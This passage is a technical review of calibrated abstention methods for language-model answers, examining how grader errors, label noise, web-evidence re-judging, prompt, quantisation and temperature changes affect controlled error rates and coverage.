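The abstract of *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger claim, that its method "remains valid under distribution shift". The method, UniCR, combines token probabilities, agreement between samples, retrieved evidence and the results of automatic checks into an estimated probability that an answer is correct. It answers only when that estimate is above a calibrated threshold.

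The method section contradicts this. Its guarantee assumes exchangeability, which Oehri and colleagues acknowledge "may be violated under hard distribution shift". In their experiments, they held out topics or recent material. They report that the error stayed controlled while coverage fell by 1 to 3 percentage points, but they give no error rates for the shifted questions. Even in the main results, average error ranged from 4.8 to 5.3 per cent across tasks, against a target of 5 per cent.

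Even without a shift, the printed threshold formula would not control the error rate. It uses only the wrong calibration answers and sets the threshold so that a share 1 − α of them pass. With α at 5 per cent, the system would give about 95 per cent of its wrong answers. If this is a misprint and the intended share is α, the formula still does not control the error rate among the answers the system gives. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and the threshold accepts 5 per cent of the wrong ones and 30 per cent of the right ones. Out of 100 questions, the system gives 2.5 wrong answers and 15 right ones, an error rate of about 14 per cent. The paper therefore gives no good reason to expect a threshold to hold the error rate to its target when the questions change.

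### The controlled error is the grader's error

Calibration controls the rate at which the grader marks accepted answers wrong. Let g be that rate and r the true error rate among accepted answers. If the grader passes a share m of the wrong answers and fails a share s of the right ones, then

g = (1 − m) r + s (1 − r)

Suppose the error rate measured by the grader, g, is exactly 10 per cent. If the grader is lenient, passing 30 per cent of wrong answers and making no other mistakes, the true error rate is 14.3 per cent. If the grader is strict, failing 5 per cent of right answers and making no other mistakes, the true error rate is 5.3 per cent, so the system abstains more than it needs to.

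Repeated splits can't reveal either problem, because the same grader marks the calibration and test answers. Wang and colleagues report in both *LEC* and *COIN* that the error stayed controlled under different grading rules. These results show that the calibration works with each grader's labels, but not that any grader is accurate.

The choice of grader can determine whether a system answers at all. Badshah and colleagues calibrated a Qwen3-14B judge that marks Qwen3-8B's answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. They checked each verdict by comparing the answer with the reference in three ways: exact match, word overlap (a token F1 of at least 0.5), and a judgement by a third model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted at a target error rate of 15 per cent.

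| Benchmark | Exact match | Word overlap | Qwen2.5-7B as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 97% | 72% | 98% |
| NQ Open | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| PopQA | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 3% | 4% | 64% |

Average error, as measured by each grader, was within the target in every case. Badshah and colleagues attribute the low coverage under the first two graders to correct answers whose wording differs from the reference. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how many grading mistakes Qwen2.5-7B makes. If a model grader tends to make the same mistakes as the answering model, it may pass wrong answers that also get low uncertainty scores. The grader's error rate on accepted answers could then be higher than its overall error rate.

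Random grading mistakes have a different effect. Salem and colleagues flipped calibration labels at random and measured the results for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge against the original labels.

| Labels flipped | Coverage | Error rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

Most accepted answers are right, so random flips turn more right labels into wrong ones than the reverse, and the threshold becomes stricter. With a tenth of labels flipped, even a set of entirely correct answers has a measured error rate of 10 per cent on average and can meet a 10 per cent target only by chance. Salem and colleagues conclude that label noise leads to caution rather than violations. That holds for these random flips, but a grader that mostly errs by passing wrong answers makes the threshold looser.

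### Judging again with new evidence

A system can also look for more information before it abstains. In the experiments by Badshah and colleagues, the judge first gives a verdict on an answer using only its own knowledge. The uncertainty score is the entropy of its probabilities for "True" and "False". If the score is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. A second threshold decides whether the system accepts the new verdict or abstains. The target limits wrong verdicts, and the judge's verdict is correct when it rejects a wrong answer.

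The table gives coverage at a 20 per cent target, with Qwen3-8B as both the answering model and the judge. The last column uses a Bonferroni correction for every pair of thresholds searched.

| Benchmark | First threshold only | Both thresholds | Both thresholds, corrected search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

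On PopQA, web evidence raised the judge's accuracy from 44 to 88 per cent. Its error rate was then below the target, so the system could accept every verdict. But on 14 to 29 per cent of questions, depending on the benchmark, the judge became less certain after seeing the evidence, and the second threshold can reject those verdicts.

Part of the gain comes from the second prompt and not from the search results. When Badshah and colleagues left the space for search results empty, coverage at the same target was 57 per cent on HotpotQA and 83 per cent on TriviaQA. They write that controls without retrieval reached at most 7 per cent coverage on HotpotQA, but their table contradicts this.

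The correction greatly reduces coverage because the search considers so many pairs. At a 10 per cent target, coverage falls from 63 to 1 per cent on TriviaQA and from 87 per cent to zero on PopQA. A preset grid of 20 values for each threshold would have only 400 pairs, and that target would then require at least 86 error-free verdicts, about half as many as with a million pairs.

Badshah and colleagues also changed the judge's uncertainty score, recalibrating each time. A score from a version of the judge fine-tuned to predict its own mistakes raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4 to 44 per cent at a 10 per cent target. On TriviaQA at a 5 per cent target, it lowered coverage from 12 per cent to zero. They report that error stayed within the target with both scores. These scores differ more than those in the comparisons of related entropies, but the judge was fine-tuned on the calibration labels.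 Each calibration question got its score from a version that had not trained on that question, which is weaker protection than using separate data.

### New prompts, models and sampling settings

Changing the prompt can alter both the answers and their scores. Salem and colleagues calibrated thresholds for a target error rate of 10 per cent with a default prompt, then switched to one that asked for step-by-step reasoning or one with formal wording.

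| Model | New prompt | Error, old threshold | Coverage, old threshold | Error, recalibrated | Coverage, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 4.3% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formal | 9.9% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Reasoning | 4.8% | 35.4% | 7.1% | 46.0% |
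| Gemma-3-4B | Formal | 6.2% | 50.4% | 7.3% | 59.9% |

With the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in only one of the six cases, but in that case it was twice the target. Recalibration brought the average error back within the target and nearly halved coverage. For the other two models, the reasoning prompt made the old threshold stricter than necessary.

When the prompt changed, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 87 to 67 per cent, while the number of wrong answers that passed rose from about 6 to 14 per 100 questions. Coverage alone would not have revealed this increase, and its fall could have looked like greater caution. Salem and colleagues explain that reasoning spread the model's probability over more options and raised its uncertainty scores. That would account for the lower coverage, but not for the additional wrong answers.

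They also tested quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit precision lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points. Average error stayed within the target, but coverage fell from 85 to 76 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 29 to 6 per cent for Gemma-3-4B. They recalibrated the threshold at each precision, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone quantised a model and kept the old threshold.

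A new sampling setting can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely outputs more often. For example, a system answering a question with two possible one-token answers might compute its uncertainty score from ten samples and accept an answer if at most one sample disagrees.

| Probability of the likelier answer at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Chance of acceptance at temperature 1 | Chance of acceptance at temperature 0.5 |
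|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 74% | 99% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 15% | 53% |

The lower temperature makes the system far more likely to accept the less certain answer, although the model itself is unchanged. If such answers are wrong more often, the error rate among accepted answers rises. Recalibrating after a temperature change needs no new labels, but a model update may also change the answers, so someone has to grade the new ones. Badshah and colleagues likewise call for recalibration after any change of task, answering model or judge.

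### From benchmarks to systems in use

All these experiments use benchmark questions, and none follows a system while people use it. In the test closest to real conditions, Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, keeping the old thresholds, questions and models. Only 47 per cent of the top-three pages overlapped on TriviaQA and 40 per cent on HotpotQA, yet average error stayed within every target. At a 10 per cent target on TriviaQA, error rose from about 8 to 9 per cent and coverage from 63 to 68 per cent. This is encouraging evidence about changing search results, but it covers one pair of models and does not test changing questions or model updates.

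A team running such a system can check the threshold by grading a random sample of accepted answers. Suppose the target error rate is 10 per cent and the team grades 100 answers, raising an alarm if 16 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 10 per cent, a false alarm occurs about 4 per cent of the time. If the rate has risen to 18 per cent, the check detects the rise about three times in four. The sample must be random rather than drawn from user reports, because users may not notice or report a fluent wrong answer.
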